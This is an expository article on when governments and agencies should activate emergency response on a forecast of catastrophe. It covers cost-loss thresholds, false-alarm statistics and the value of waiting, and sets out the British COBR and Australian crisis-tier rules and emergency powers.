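# Activating emergency response on a forecast of catastrophe: triggers, forecast errors, false activations and AI incidents

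## The decision to act before harm occurs

Activation is the formal decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to bring an emergency plan, a command structure or a set of legal powers into force. Most activations come after harm has begun, for example when a river floods or hospitals fill. Some emergency frameworks also allow activation on forecast, where projected harm justifies the response before the harm occurs. Governments activate on forecast for storms, epidemics and nuclear accidents, and aid agencies do so for floods and droughts. Some developers of artificial intelligence have begun to reason similarly about their own systems.

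The main argument for acting on a forecast is that clearing a coast, staffing field hospitals or moving food into a region takes days. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical lead time for an evacuation decision, meaning the interval between activation and the expected harm. Officials who wait for confirmed harm will start too late, but early action often proves unnecessary. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) modelled the motion of Atlantic storms from historical tracks and found that if officials tolerate no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations would be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. Greater diligence would not lower this rate, because it results from how long evacuations take and how uncertain storm tracks are that far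 ahead.

A trigger is the condition that leads to activation. It can be fixed, meaning a threshold set in advance, such as a river level or a forecast probability, or discretionary, meaning a judgement left to a named person. In both cases somebody has to decide how likely and how bad the projected harm must be to justify acting. The most developed answer to that question comes from meteorology.

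### Whether, when and how severe

A forecast of catastrophe combines estimates of whether an event will happen, when it will happen, and how severe it will be. One estimate can be right while another is wrong. Forecasters may know almost to the hour when a hurricane will cross a coast and still misjudge its strength. For earthquakes, timing is usually the least reliable estimate. But for many hazards, severity is the hardest to forecast, and it is also the estimate that justifies a catastrophe-level response.

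A small forecast error can become a large error in the predicted harm, partly because harm depends on more than the hazard. The same wind does very different damage over farmland and over a city, so a modest error in a storm's track can greatly change the predicted loss. Errors also grow when a hazard compounds. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a multiplicative phenomenon of this kind and object to forecasting it with a single number. If each infected person infects 1.3 others, one case leads to about 14 in the tenth round of infection; if each infects 1.5, it leads to about 58. That difference in the infection rate would be hard to detect early on, but it changes the forecast about fourfold.

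Then there is the shortage of cases. Forecasters learn from being wrong, and extreme events give them few chances to be wrong.

### The four outcomes of a trigger

A yes-or-no trigger has four possible outcomes. In the table, *a* to *d* are the number of times each outcome occurs, C is the cost of activating, and L is the loss if the event happens and nobody has prepared.

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
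|---|---|---|
| Activated | Hit (*a*): cost C | False alarm (*b*): cost C |
| Not activated | Miss (*c*): loss L | Correct inaction (*d*): no cost |

Here, a false alarm, or false activation, is a response to forecast harm that does not occur, whether or not the decision to respond was sound. A miss, or missed activation, occurs when the response starts too late or never starts.

Two ratios summarise most of what people want to know about a trigger. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014), defines them as follows:

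$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{a}{a+c} \qquad \text{false-alarm ratio} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The hit rate is the share of events that the trigger caught. The false-alarm ratio is the share of activations not followed by an event. WMO advises reading the two together, because activating constantly raises the hit rate to 100% and activating almost never keeps the false-alarm ratio low.

A third measure, the false-alarm *rate*, is often confused with the false-alarm ratio because the names are so similar. The rate, *b*/(*b*+*d*), is the share of quiet occasions on which an alarm went out. The two differ widely in John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884, a famous early data set. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes occurred without a forecast, and on 2,680 occasions he forecast no tornado and none occurred. His hit rate was 55% and his false-alarm ratio was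 72%, but his false-alarm rate was under 3%, so a critic and a defender of the same system can both cite correct figures.

All of this depends on being able to tell afterwards which box a case belongs in, which requires a stated event, place and period. Loosely worded triggers don't meet this requirement. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, point out that when the decision process is not adequately defined, two forecasters with identical assessments of a hazard could issue different warnings, and nobody can properly score either warning.

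### The cost-loss rule

The ratios describe a trigger's record, but setting the threshold also requires knowing what the outcomes cost. The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström took these costs into account in papers of 1919 and 1922. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) recounts that he characterised each user of a forecast by the ratio between the cost of protection and the "risked value" if the user does not protect. Weather forecasters still use the idea. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learned global weather model, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, both use it to score their forecasts.

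The derivation is short. Suppose the probability of the event is *p*. Activating costs C whatever happens. Not activating costs L if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, so the average cost of inaction is *p* × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than *p*L, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Protection is rarely complete, but this rule, called the cost-loss rule, can allow for that. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* shows that the rule still holds if L stands only for the part of the loss that acting would avoid, which is what L means from here on. A response that costs little compared with the disaster can therefore still have a high threshold if it would hardly reduce the loss.

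Suppose activation costs 20 million and would avoid 1 billion of loss if the catastrophe occurred. The threshold for activating is then a 2% probability of catastrophe, which is 20 million divided by 1 billion. Suppose also that the forecaster is well calibrated, so that 2% forecasts come true 2% of the time. If the leader activates whenever the forecast is exactly 2%, then on average 49 of every 50 activations are false. Those 50 activations cost 1 billion in total and avoid 1 billion of loss, so the policy breaks even. If the forecast is 4% each time, 24 of every 25 activations are still false, a false-alarm ratio of 96%, but the 25 activations cost 500 million and avoid 1 billion of loss, twice what they cost.

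Thresholds this low are common in ordinary commerce. Richardson collects published cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same reasoning to the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's labour worth 10 dollars when they respond to an alarm, and they stand to save three sheep worth 200 dollars each. The ratio of cost to potential loss is 60 to 600 dollars, or 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, but forecasts well above the threshold lower that share. If forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only 45% of alarms would be false at a 10% threshold. When the event is rare, most forecasts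 are near the bottom of the range, and the share of false alarms rises towards 90%.

The rule also explains why a single official threshold suits some people and fails others. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of rain in winter 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit from a yes-or-no forecast, though many of them did benefit once they had probabilities and could choose their own threshold. Anyone who writes a fixed trigger into a plan is therefore assuming a cost-loss ratio, even if the plan doesn't state it.

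### A false activation and a bad decision

So a false activation is weak evidence of a bad decision. In the 2% example, a leader who follows the rule perfectly still has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that 50 activations in a row all turn out false, and would struggle to explain that record to a parliamentary committee. Similarly, if the forecast was 1% and the catastrophe happened, the decision not to activate was still correct given what was known.

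The public tends to judge forecasts only after disasters, which rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this effect in 10,000 simulated cases, comparing the best possible forecast with a deliberately misguided one made by adding a large constant to it every time. Over all cases, the exaggerated forecast had a mean error of 2.51, about four times the best forecast's 0.64. But when only the most extreme 5% of outcomes were counted, the exaggerated forecast had the lower mean error, 1.16 against 1.35.

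Forecasters can face personal consequences. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which an earlier ruling had cut to two years.

The remedy is to sort cases by forecast instead of by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts of similar value and averaging the outcomes in each group. For a trigger set at 2%, the reviewer would collect every forecast near 2%, including those that led to no activation, and check whether the predicted event occurred in about one in 50 cases. This works well for rain, but for catastrophes each group may contain only one or a few cases. The reviewer can then only examine the reasoning: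 what the forecasters knew, what probability they gave, and whether the estimates of C and L were sensible.

### When severity varies

So far the event has had one size. In practice a forecast covers a range of outcomes, and the quantity to set against the cost of activation is the expected avoidable loss, the sum of each outcome's probability times the loss that acting would avoid:

$$\sum_i p_i L_i > C$$

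Suppose activation still costs 20 million. There is a 9% chance of a severe event, in which acting would avoid 50 million in losses, and a 1% chance of a catastrophic one, in which acting would avoid 2 billion. The expected savings are 4.5 million from the severe case and 20 million from the catastrophic case. Their total, 24.5 million, exceeds the activation cost, so acting is worthwhile. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.5% instead, the expected savings from that case would fall to 10 million and the total to 14.5 million, which is less than the activation cost.

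The chance of a severe event or worse has barely moved, from 10% to 9.5%, and a leader who heard only that figure would see no reason to change course. The decision changed because the probability of catastrophe moved by half a percentage point and crossed the break-even point of 0.775%. The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If its probability stayed at 1% but acting would avoid losses of 1.5 billion instead of 2 billion, the total expected benefit would drop to 19.5 million, just short of the cost of acting.

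Hardly anyone can estimate the probability of a rare event precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. WMO suggests about 100 cases as a reasonable sample for scoring forecasts. In 100 comparable cases, an event with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never occurring, and an event with a probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance. A record with no events is therefore compatible with both probabilities, even though they lead to opposite decisions.

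Computer forecasts have a similar problem. Weather models produce an ensemble, many runs from slightly different starting points, and *MW-Nowcast* takes the share of runs that exceed a rainfall threshold as the probability of exceeding it. In an ensemble of 50, each run adds 2 percentage points to that probability, so one stray run would be enough to activate the trigger in the first example. Richardson accordingly finds that for rare events, users with low cost-loss ratios could keep benefiting as ensembles grow to several hundred members, well past the size at which other users stop benefiting.

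For some hazards, even a long record of past events does not give a reliable estimate of the expected loss. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the statistics of extremes to epidemic deaths and finds them so fat-tailed, or dominated by the few largest events, that the fitted distribution has no finite average. The true expected toll is finite because the world's population caps it, but the average of past epidemics is a poor guide to it, since the next very large one could outweigh all the rest. The paper concludes that uncertainty about the parameters easily invalidates both point estimates and scenario analyses, which include calculations like the one above.

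*Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) tested forecasts of magnetic disturbance around the poles against increasingly severe thresholds. With the base model, the range of cost-loss ratios at which the forecast was worth using narrowed steadily as the events became more extreme. With a second model that also used measurements of solar wind turbulence, the upper end of that range stayed roughly the same. The right extra data can evidently prevent part of the decline in a forecast's usefulness for extreme events, at least where such events are frequent enough to test against.

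Many warning services use a risk matrix, a grid of severity against probability in which each cell has a warning level. Taggart and Wilke show that a plausible matrix can produce a warning for the less dangerous of two forecasts. Suppose a service warns only when the probability in some severity category reaches 10%. One forecast gives 9% each to moderate, severe and extreme rainfall. Another gives 11% to moderate rainfall and nothing above it. Only the second produces a warning, although the first carries a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, including an 18% chance of severe or extreme rain. They propose calculating the probability of "at least this severe" at every level and issuing the highest warning that results. The same flaw could affect any catastrophe trigger based on the probability of one named scenario.

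### The value of waiting

The cost-loss rule treats activation as a single choice between now and never, but the leader can usually wait for the next forecast. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, criticise the standard framing for omitting this option. They model hurricane preparation as a sequence of decisions in which the decision-maker takes into account that later forecasts will be more accurate.

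In the earlier example, activation costs 20 million and would avoid 1 billion in losses. If today's forecast is 4%, acting now has an expected gain of 40 million less 20 million, or 20 million. The leader could instead wait a day, by which time the forecast in this example will either have risen to 20% or dropped to zero. Waiting saves the 20 million if the threat disappears, but it also reduces the losses a response can still avoid. If 600 million remains avoidable tomorrow, activating at 20% has an expected gain of 120 million less 20 million, or 100 million. The forecast has a one-in-five chance of reaching 20%, so waiting is worth 20 million today, the same as acting now. The leader should wait if more than 600 million would remain avoidable tomorrow, and act now if less would.

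When waiting is possible, the probability needed to justify acting immediately is therefore higher than C/L. At exactly 2%, the expected gain from acting now is zero, so it is better to wait if the forecast will improve while the response is still worth its cost. The simple rule of acting when the probability exceeds C/L is right only when this is the last chance to act, or when nothing useful will be learned in time.

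How much forecasters learn by waiting varies by hazard and place. For evacuation decisions made 48 to 72 hours ahead, Regnier calculates that in some regions every six hours cut from the required lead time can reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10%. Her earlier study estimated that cutting lead times from 72 to 48 hours in major population centres would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. These gains come from faster preparation and require no improvement in forecasting. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on disaster logistics, argues that planners should decide when to dispatch supplies based on the whole curve of forecast accuracy over time. Some forecasts sharpen only shortly before landfall, while others settle early, after which waiting only uses up time. The tutorial's curves are conceptual sketches, and planners would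 need real ones, which *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* proposes to supply by forecasting how much the forecast itself will improve.

A leader can also use graded activation, taking cheap, reversible measures when the probability is low and costly ones when it is high. Each step has its own C and L, and so its own threshold. Putting staff on call at a 1% probability may make sense even when evacuating does not, and it can slow the loss of options while the leader waits. Taggart and Wilke build something similar into warnings, with separate matrices for long, medium and short range, so the same severity and probability can carry a higher warning level as the hazard approaches.

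### Limits of the rule

The cost-loss rule requires a calibrated probability, meaning that events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that the threshold equals the cost-loss ratio when the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The study does not adopt that threshold for operational use, even though data on road ice are plentiful. Forecasters can usually correct a biased probability by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, but they cannot do this for an event without precedent.

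One response is to decide without probabilities. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) treats "mini-max" decisions alongside optimum ones. A minimax decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of activating is the cost C, and the worst outcome of holding back is the loss L, so the rule is to activate whenever C is smaller than L, however unlikely the catastrophe. Applied as a standing policy, this would keep the emergency response permanently active. Decision-makers therefore still need some judgement of likelihood, even if it is only a minimum probability below which nobody acts.

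People also respond to the record of past alarms. Roulston and Smith model compliance with warnings as falling when a lower threshold produces more false alarms. Under one simple assumption about compliance, the best threshold for a very low cost-loss ratio is about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather. The case for a high threshold is weaker for catastrophes. Where confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, they find that raising the threshold saves less than 5%. They also say the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. Lost compliance matters mainly for measures that need public cooperation, which moving medical stocks to a warehouse does not.

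Another assumption is that the same person pays C and would suffer L. In an evacuation, the official decides, households and shopkeepers pay, and the people saved may live elsewhere. Even if the total cost is 20 million against an expected loss of 40 million, a fishing port may lose a season's income to protect a city. The official also faces private costs and losses, in reputation, career and perhaps criminal liability, and their ratio may differ from the public one. Fear of blame for a missed activation lowers the official's own threshold for acting, while fear of ridicule for a false activation raises it.

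The rule is hardest to apply to extraordinary powers, such as curfews, compulsory closures or the suspension of normal procedure, because what they take from people has no market price. Richardson offers a way to include these burdens. The best outcome, where nothing happens and nobody acts, is given a value of 1, and the unprotected catastrophe a value of 0. The decision-maker then states the chance of catastrophe at which they would just accept the burden of acting. That chance is the threshold, and for anyone averse to risk it lies below C/L. The threshold therefore depends on someone's preferences, and when the powers are used on other people, it is far from clear whose preferences should count.

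Richardson's result also requires that the consequences stay fixed over time, but the cost of an emergency power grows until the stand-down, the decision to end the activation and return to normal arrangements. If the 20 million in the first example was based on ten days of emergency measures and the stand-down comes after thirty, the cost is closer to 60 million, and the threshold should have been 6%.

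## British and Australian rules for catastrophic crises

The British and Australian governments both publish rules for responding to national crises, but neither set of rules specifies a probability or a cost. The rules describe the kind of event that calls for a national response and list who should assess it, leaving officials considerable room for judgement. Anyone who wants to activate a response on a forecast has to ask whether the wording covers harm that hasn't happened yet. They also have to ask what activation would allow them to do, since officials can convene ministers with a phone call but need a law to impose a curfew.

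### How Britain activates COBR

The British rules are in the Cabinet Office's *Amber Book* (2025), a guide to how central government handles a crisis. It describes three tiers of response. Police, councils, the health service and other local bodies deal with most emergencies themselves. If a crisis is too large or complicated for them, a lead department takes over, usually the ministry already responsible for that kind of risk. The top tier is COBR, a Cabinet committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, which has its own staff to run the response between meetings.

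The process begins when the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, learns of an incident. The news may come from a lead department, local responders, the press, or the National Security Watchkeepers, who monitor events around the clock. Cabinet Office staff and the lead department then assess whether the incident threatens or involves serious harm, how many sectors it affects, and whether the lead department can still coordinate the response through its own structures. They also consider how much attention Parliament, the media and the public are paying, and any effect on British interests and nationals abroad.

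If the incident meets the threshold, the Cabinet Office and the lead department advise the Prime Minister's Office to activate COBR, and the Prime Minister's Office decides. If it does not, the lead department stays in charge, the Cabinet Office monitors the incident, and activation is reconsidered if the situation gets worse.

The Cabinet Office sets a loose threshold, using criteria it calls indicative. They include consequences felt nationally, effects that cascade across sectors or borders, significant reputational risk, and a rare event that differs substantially from what planners had assumed. None of the criteria is numerical, and the flow chart of the process has no deadlines.

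Britain has no separate tier for catastrophe, but the Cabinet Office distinguishes "whole-of-system" crises, in which cascading damage requires an enormous effort from government and society over a long period. It plans for these with the lead department and leads the response, but their acute phase is handled through COBR, as in any other serious crisis.

### Where a forecast can enter

The British definition of an emergency covers any event or situation that "causes or may cause serious damage" to human welfare, the environment or national security, so it can include damage that is only forecast. The Cabinet Office adds that central government still has to respond when the damage has yet to occur. It calls a crisis with days, weeks or months of lead time a "rising tide". Examples include a new infectious disease spreading in another country, signs that a supplier of critical public services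 may become insolvent, and a Met Office notice of severe weather in seven days' time. A cyber attack on the health service would be a "rapid onset" crisis.

Officials can do a lot about a "rising tide" crisis without activating COBR. The Cabinet Office assesses the most significant risks over the coming six months and separately tracks those that show signs of causing serious disruption within six weeks. If a risk appears to be worsening, staff can ask for regular situation reports, brief ministers, or run an exercise to identify the decisions ministers would face. The government can also call in scientists early, as it did in 2024 when it convened its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies as a precaution during an outbreak of bird flu in American livestock. These steps are a form of graded activation, though the Cabinet Office doesn't attach a probability to each one.

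Response plans for particular risks may also contain thresholds that officials have agreed in advance. When an event crosses one, the Cabinet Office will advise the Prime Minister's Office to activate COBR, but the Prime Minister's Office can decline. The thresholds are still useful because they make it harder for the question of activation to stall at a lower level.

The Cabinet Office writes that there is no presumption in favour of a central response, but that in cases of doubt it is "generally better" to activate one, even if officials later stand it down. This advice applies the cost-loss rule without calculating a threshold. If convening COBR cost £200,000 in staff time and interrupted work, and starting early would avoid £100 million of loss, the threshold probability would be only 0.2%. The true cost is probably higher, because activation is a signal for departments to move people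 and money away from other work, and they may take it less seriously if it often proves unnecessary.

The British activation chart starts with a box marked "Incident occurs", but the Cabinet Office defines an incident broadly, as an event that is, or could lead to, a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A storm out at sea would qualify. A forecast with no event behind it fits less well, such as a new analysis concluding that a familiar danger is ten times likelier than previously thought. The government's risk monitoring might pick it up, but someone would then have to decide that a change in an estimate counts as an incident.

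The assessment questions also work better for visible harm than for forecast harm. Suppose the Met Office reports a storm seven days away with a 5% chance of catastrophic coastal flooding. The storm threatens serious harm, but so far it has affected no sectors, the lead department is coping easily, and hardly anyone is paying attention. Those last three answers favour waiting, although none of them is evidence about how bad the flood would be. For a rising tide emergency like this, officials could sensibly ask instead how many sectors the flood would hit and whether the lead department could cope then. Public attention is harder to use as a criterion, because most of it comes after the damage.

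### Planning for the worst plausible case

The National Security Risk Assessment gives departments an idea of what to prepare for. It is a classified document, with a public version called the National Risk Register, and covers the most serious risks facing the UK over the next two to five years. Each risk has a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the Cabinet Office defines as the worst plausible form of the risk once planners have discounted highly unlikely variations. Planners add a second scenario for a risk only if that scenario would have substantially different effects or need very different preparation. Experts from government, industry, charities and universities review the assessments.

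Planners use the scenarios to build capacity. Floods, chemical accidents and terrorist attacks can all force people out of their homes, so a government that can evacuate a town for one can largely do so for the others. Planners can work out how many buses and beds they would want in a bad case without knowing which disaster will come or listing every possible one.

A reasonable worst-case scenario is a poor forecast of severity, however. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flood next week, and one flood in 20 is as bad as the worst-case scenario. Acting early would avoid £100 million of loss in an ordinary flood and £2 billion in the worst case. The expected saving is 10% of (95% × £100 million + 5% × £2 billion), or £19.5 million. A minister who treated the worst-case scenario as the forecast would calculate 10% of £2 billion, or £200 million, which is about ten times too much. If activation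 cost £50 million, the minister would go ahead even though the expected saving was less than half the cost. The public can also mistake a planning scenario for a forecast, as happened in 2009 with a British planning figure for influenza deaths.

The reasonable worst case can also understate the risk. Planners discard highly unlikely variations, which for some hazards account for much of the expected loss. A government that has prepared fully for its reasonable worst case may still be unprepared for the most damaging event.

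### Emergency powers in Britain

COBR can commit the whole government to a course of action, because decisions of a ministerial Cabinet committee bind every minister. It can't give ministers power over the public, which must come from existing law, a new Act of Parliament, or emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The monarch makes these regulations by Order in Council, a formal order made on the advice of ministers. A senior minister can make them instead if arranging an Order would cause serious delay.

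The Act sets three conditions for making emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur". The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it, and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers can meet the necessity condition only if relying on their existing legal powers would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.

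The words "about to occur" plainly allow regulations before harm, but they concern timing more than probability. A disaster that is 90% likely next year is hardly about to occur, and it is unclear whether one that is 5% likely tomorrow would qualify. The Act's definition of an emergency helps in some cases, because it covers an event or situation that *threatens* serious damage. If engineers find a crack in a dam above a town, the threatening situation already exists, and ministers could argue that the emergency is occurring even if the chance of collapse is only 5%. If forecasters predict that a storm in ten days might crack the dam, ministers would have to rely on "about to occur" and might have to wait. So the law may permit action on a fairly small probability when something visible has gone wrong, but it is much less clear whether it permits action on the same probability when that comes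 only from a model.

The regulations can require people to leave a place, ban travel and public gatherings, and allow the government to take or destroy property. Because these powers are so broad, Parliament limited them. The measures must be in proportion to the emergency, and they can't introduce conscription, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. They expire after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold.

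The expiry date is important when activation rests on a forecast, because a forecast threat may fade without an obvious end. A 30-day limit forces ministers to make the case again with newer forecasts. The government decides collectively to stand COBR down, based on whether the response has met its objectives, whether the situation has stabilised, and whether another structure would now suit the situation better.

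These powers are a last resort in both law and practice. The government never used them during the COVID-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health legislation and a new Coronavirus Act. Ministers still activated the crisis machinery. COBR met, and later handed over to Cabinet committees on strategy and operations.

### Australia's four tiers

Australia's states and territories respond first to disasters within their borders. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024), the federal government supports them when it judges that a crisis exceeds their capacity or "is expected to exceed" it. The level of federal coordination depends on a four-tier scale.

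| Tier | Severity and complexity | Federal role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited | The responsible agency gives support |
| 2 | Major | The responsible agency coordinates |
| 3 | Severe | The responsible agency coordinates |
| 4 | Extreme to catastrophic | The National Emergency Management Agency coordinates |

The agency that coordinates the response depends on the hazard. The health department coordinates for epidemics, for example, and the Department of Home Affairs for cyber incidents. Some proposals would add AI to the list of hazards. A senior official in the responsible agency, such as the Chief Medical Officer for a public health crisis, assesses the crisis and sets the tier. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet can also start a federal response, choose the initial tier or change it later, so the response doesn't have to move up one tier at a time.

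At Tier 4 the Prime Minister becomes the lead minister, who oversees the federal response, coordinates with other ministers and the states, and speaks for the government. The Prime Minister can delegate that role or choose to lead at a lower tier. Officials therefore do much of the activating before the Prime Minister takes charge. As with COBR, reaching the top tier creates no new legal powers.

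The rules define a crisis as an event that needs an immediate federal response to manage "potential or realised acute consequences", so potential harm is enough. In the near-term preparedness phase, officials must rapidly prepare for the "forecast or potential impacts" of an imminent crisis, and the department expects faster decisions and more coordination across government.

The description of Tier 4, by contrast, describes a country after the disaster. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet writes that a Tier 4 crisis may have wide-ranging harmful impacts across several jurisdictions and catastrophic impacts on Australians. It may also "have overwhelmed" the country's systems and resources and disabled parts of its government. With a cyclone still three days offshore, almost nothing in the description would be true yet, except perhaps the complexity of the crisis.

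That doesn't prohibit moving to Tier 4 on a forecast. The department says only that such a crisis *may* have these features, so none is required, and an official who expected them could argue for Tier 4 at once. But someone who preferred to wait could cite the same list to argue that the crisis hadn't reached Tier 4. For natural disasters, the delay might do fairly little harm, because the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) already coordinates those at every tier and the Prime Minister can step in early. For a pandemic or a cyber attack, waiting means that another agency has to hand coordination to NEMA just when the crisis is becoming catastrophic.

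The rules for less extreme disasters are clearer about acting early. The *COMDISPLAN Australian Government Disaster Response Plan* (2025), from the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA), covers practical help to the states. One senior NEMA official can activate it when an event "is imminent, or has occurred". A state can ask for help if its resources are likely to run out. In certain circumstances, the federal crisis team can also ask agencies to move resources into position before the disaster strikes and before any state has formally requested help.

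The resources required can't fully explain this difference. Moving aircraft and crews takes fewer resources than most emergency measures, but so does activating Tier 4, which mainly changes who coordinates and who speaks for the government. The argument for calling COBR in doubtful cases applies equally to Tier 4. A needless activation would take senior people away from other work for a few days, while a late one could slow the response to a national catastrophe.

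### The catastrophic crisis plan

The more detailed rules for the worst events may be in the Australian Government Catastrophic Crisis Plan, or AUSCATPLAN. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists it as the plan for catastrophic crises and names the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) as the agency responsible. The plan's text does not appear to be public. NEMA's web page on its role and plans, *Crisis management arrangements*, lists COMDISPLAN and a plan for falling space debris but not AUSCATPLAN, though this doesn't prove the plan is secret. Without the text, people outside government can't tell whether the plan allows activation before impact, or on what evidence.

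An older plan for catastrophes, probably its predecessor, is public. Emergency Management Australia's *NATCATDISPLAN National Catastrophic Natural Disaster Plan* (2010) was for disasters so severe that they overwhelmed a state's emergency services and left its government unable to manage the response. Normally, the Prime Minister and the leader of the affected state had to agree to activate it. If the disaster prevented contact with anyone in authority there, the Prime Minister could activate the plan alone after consulting the other states and the most senior official who could be reached. If the Prime Minister was also unavailable, the most senior elected representative or public official in the federal government could activate it.

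NATCATDISPLAN has no clause on activation before impact. All of it is written as though the disaster has already happened, which is understandable for a plan mainly concerned with the loss of a state government. The Prime Minister and a state leader could perhaps have agreed to activate it as a cyclone approached, but they would have had to stretch its scope, which covered disasters that overwhelm a government's capability and remove its ability to respond. There was still a real opportunity to plan ahead, because a state leader can agree who should take over, and on what terms, far more easily before a storm than after it has cut off the capital.

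These gaps in the 2010 plan are not evidence that AUSCATPLAN has the same ones. AUSCATPLAN covers catastrophic crises of every kind, whereas the old plan covered natural disasters, and the government has rewritten the wider framework since 2010. The 2010 text shows only that Australian planners at the time expected a catastrophe to be obvious once it arrived.

### Declaring a national emergency

Legal powers are separate in Australia too. Under the National Emergency Declaration Act 2020, the Governor-General, who represents the monarch, can declare a national emergency if the Prime Minister is satisfied that an emergency has recently occurred, is occurring or "is likely to occur", and that it has caused, is causing or is likely to cause nationally significant harm. This means harm to life, health, the environment, property or essential services that has a significant national impact.

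Two further conditions apply. The affected states must have asked for the declaration, or the Prime Minister must be satisfied that there is another ground for it, such as that the states can't practicably make a request or that the emergency affects federal interests. The declaration must also be desirable so that ministers can use particular emergency powers in federal law. It lets ministers, among other things, relax some administrative requirements and use special powers in other Acts.

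The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the Act makes it seem narrower, because the only example given is an emergency that "is causing" nationally significant harm. The department presents this as one of several circumstances and refers officials to a separate guide for the legal thresholds. But anyone relying on the summary under pressure could easily conclude that harm must already be occurring, which the Act does not require.

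Australia's test depends on how likely a disaster is, and Britain's on how imminent it is. A disaster that forecasters think probable in two months could meet the Australian test and fail the British one. An unlikely but imminent catastrophe could do the reverse. In the last section's first example, the cost-loss rule favoured acting at any probability above 2%, but a 2% chance of catastrophe is not "likely" in ordinary English. Lawyers sometimes read the word more generously, to mean a real chance, and a Prime Minister might rely on that reading. The likelihood requirement applies to the harm as well as the emergency, which weakens the argument about the cracked dam. The crack may already be an emergency, but the Prime Minister would still have to be satisfied that nationally significant harm was likely.

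An Australian declaration can last for up to three months, and the Governor-General can extend it by up to three months at a time. Each period can be about three times as long as the limit for a set of British emergency regulations. The longer limit suits a slow disaster, but after a false activation, more depends on whether the Prime Minister is willing to end the declaration early.

### The case for discretion and its weaknesses

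The best reason to leave activation to judgement is that nobody can write a threshold for an event they haven't imagined. In Britain, a rare event that departs from planning assumptions is itself a reason to activate COBR. If no department is obviously responsible, the Cabinet Office coordinates until one is. In Australia, NEMA is the default coordinator for a novel hazard, and the emergency management minister is the default lead.

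Leaders using their judgement can also consider facts that a fixed threshold leaves out. They may know that a second crisis already needs the army, that the damage is deliberate and the attacker may strike again, or that tomorrow's forecast will be much more accurate than today's. Any of these could change the decision even if the forecast probability stayed the same.

The weakness of these rules is that they don't require a hesitant leader to act. British officials may advise activation because an event has crossed a threshold in their own plan, but the Prime Minister's Office may still prefer to wait. Two Australian officials may look at the same forecast and choose different tiers, one Tier 3 and the other Tier 4, without either breaking a rule. Loosely worded weather warnings have the same problem, but the consequences are larger in a catastrophic crisis. A leader who waits can also easily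 defend the decision, because there was no agreed probability above which waiting was wrong.

Discretion can also fail because people are unsure who should use it. In Australia, the lead official, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the Prime Minister can each raise the level of response. This creates more chances for someone to act, but each may assume that another will.

There is some evidence that this was a problem. The Australian National Audit Office's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) found that earlier versions of the framework did not clearly define roles and responsibilities. It was published in October 2024, a month after the department issued its rewritten framework. Changes between 2020 and 2023 were administrative and recorded arrangements that were already operating. Before a review in 2023, nobody had carried out a structured assessment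 of whether the framework's systems and processes were ready, so the government went through a national catastrophe, the COVID-19 pandemic, without one.

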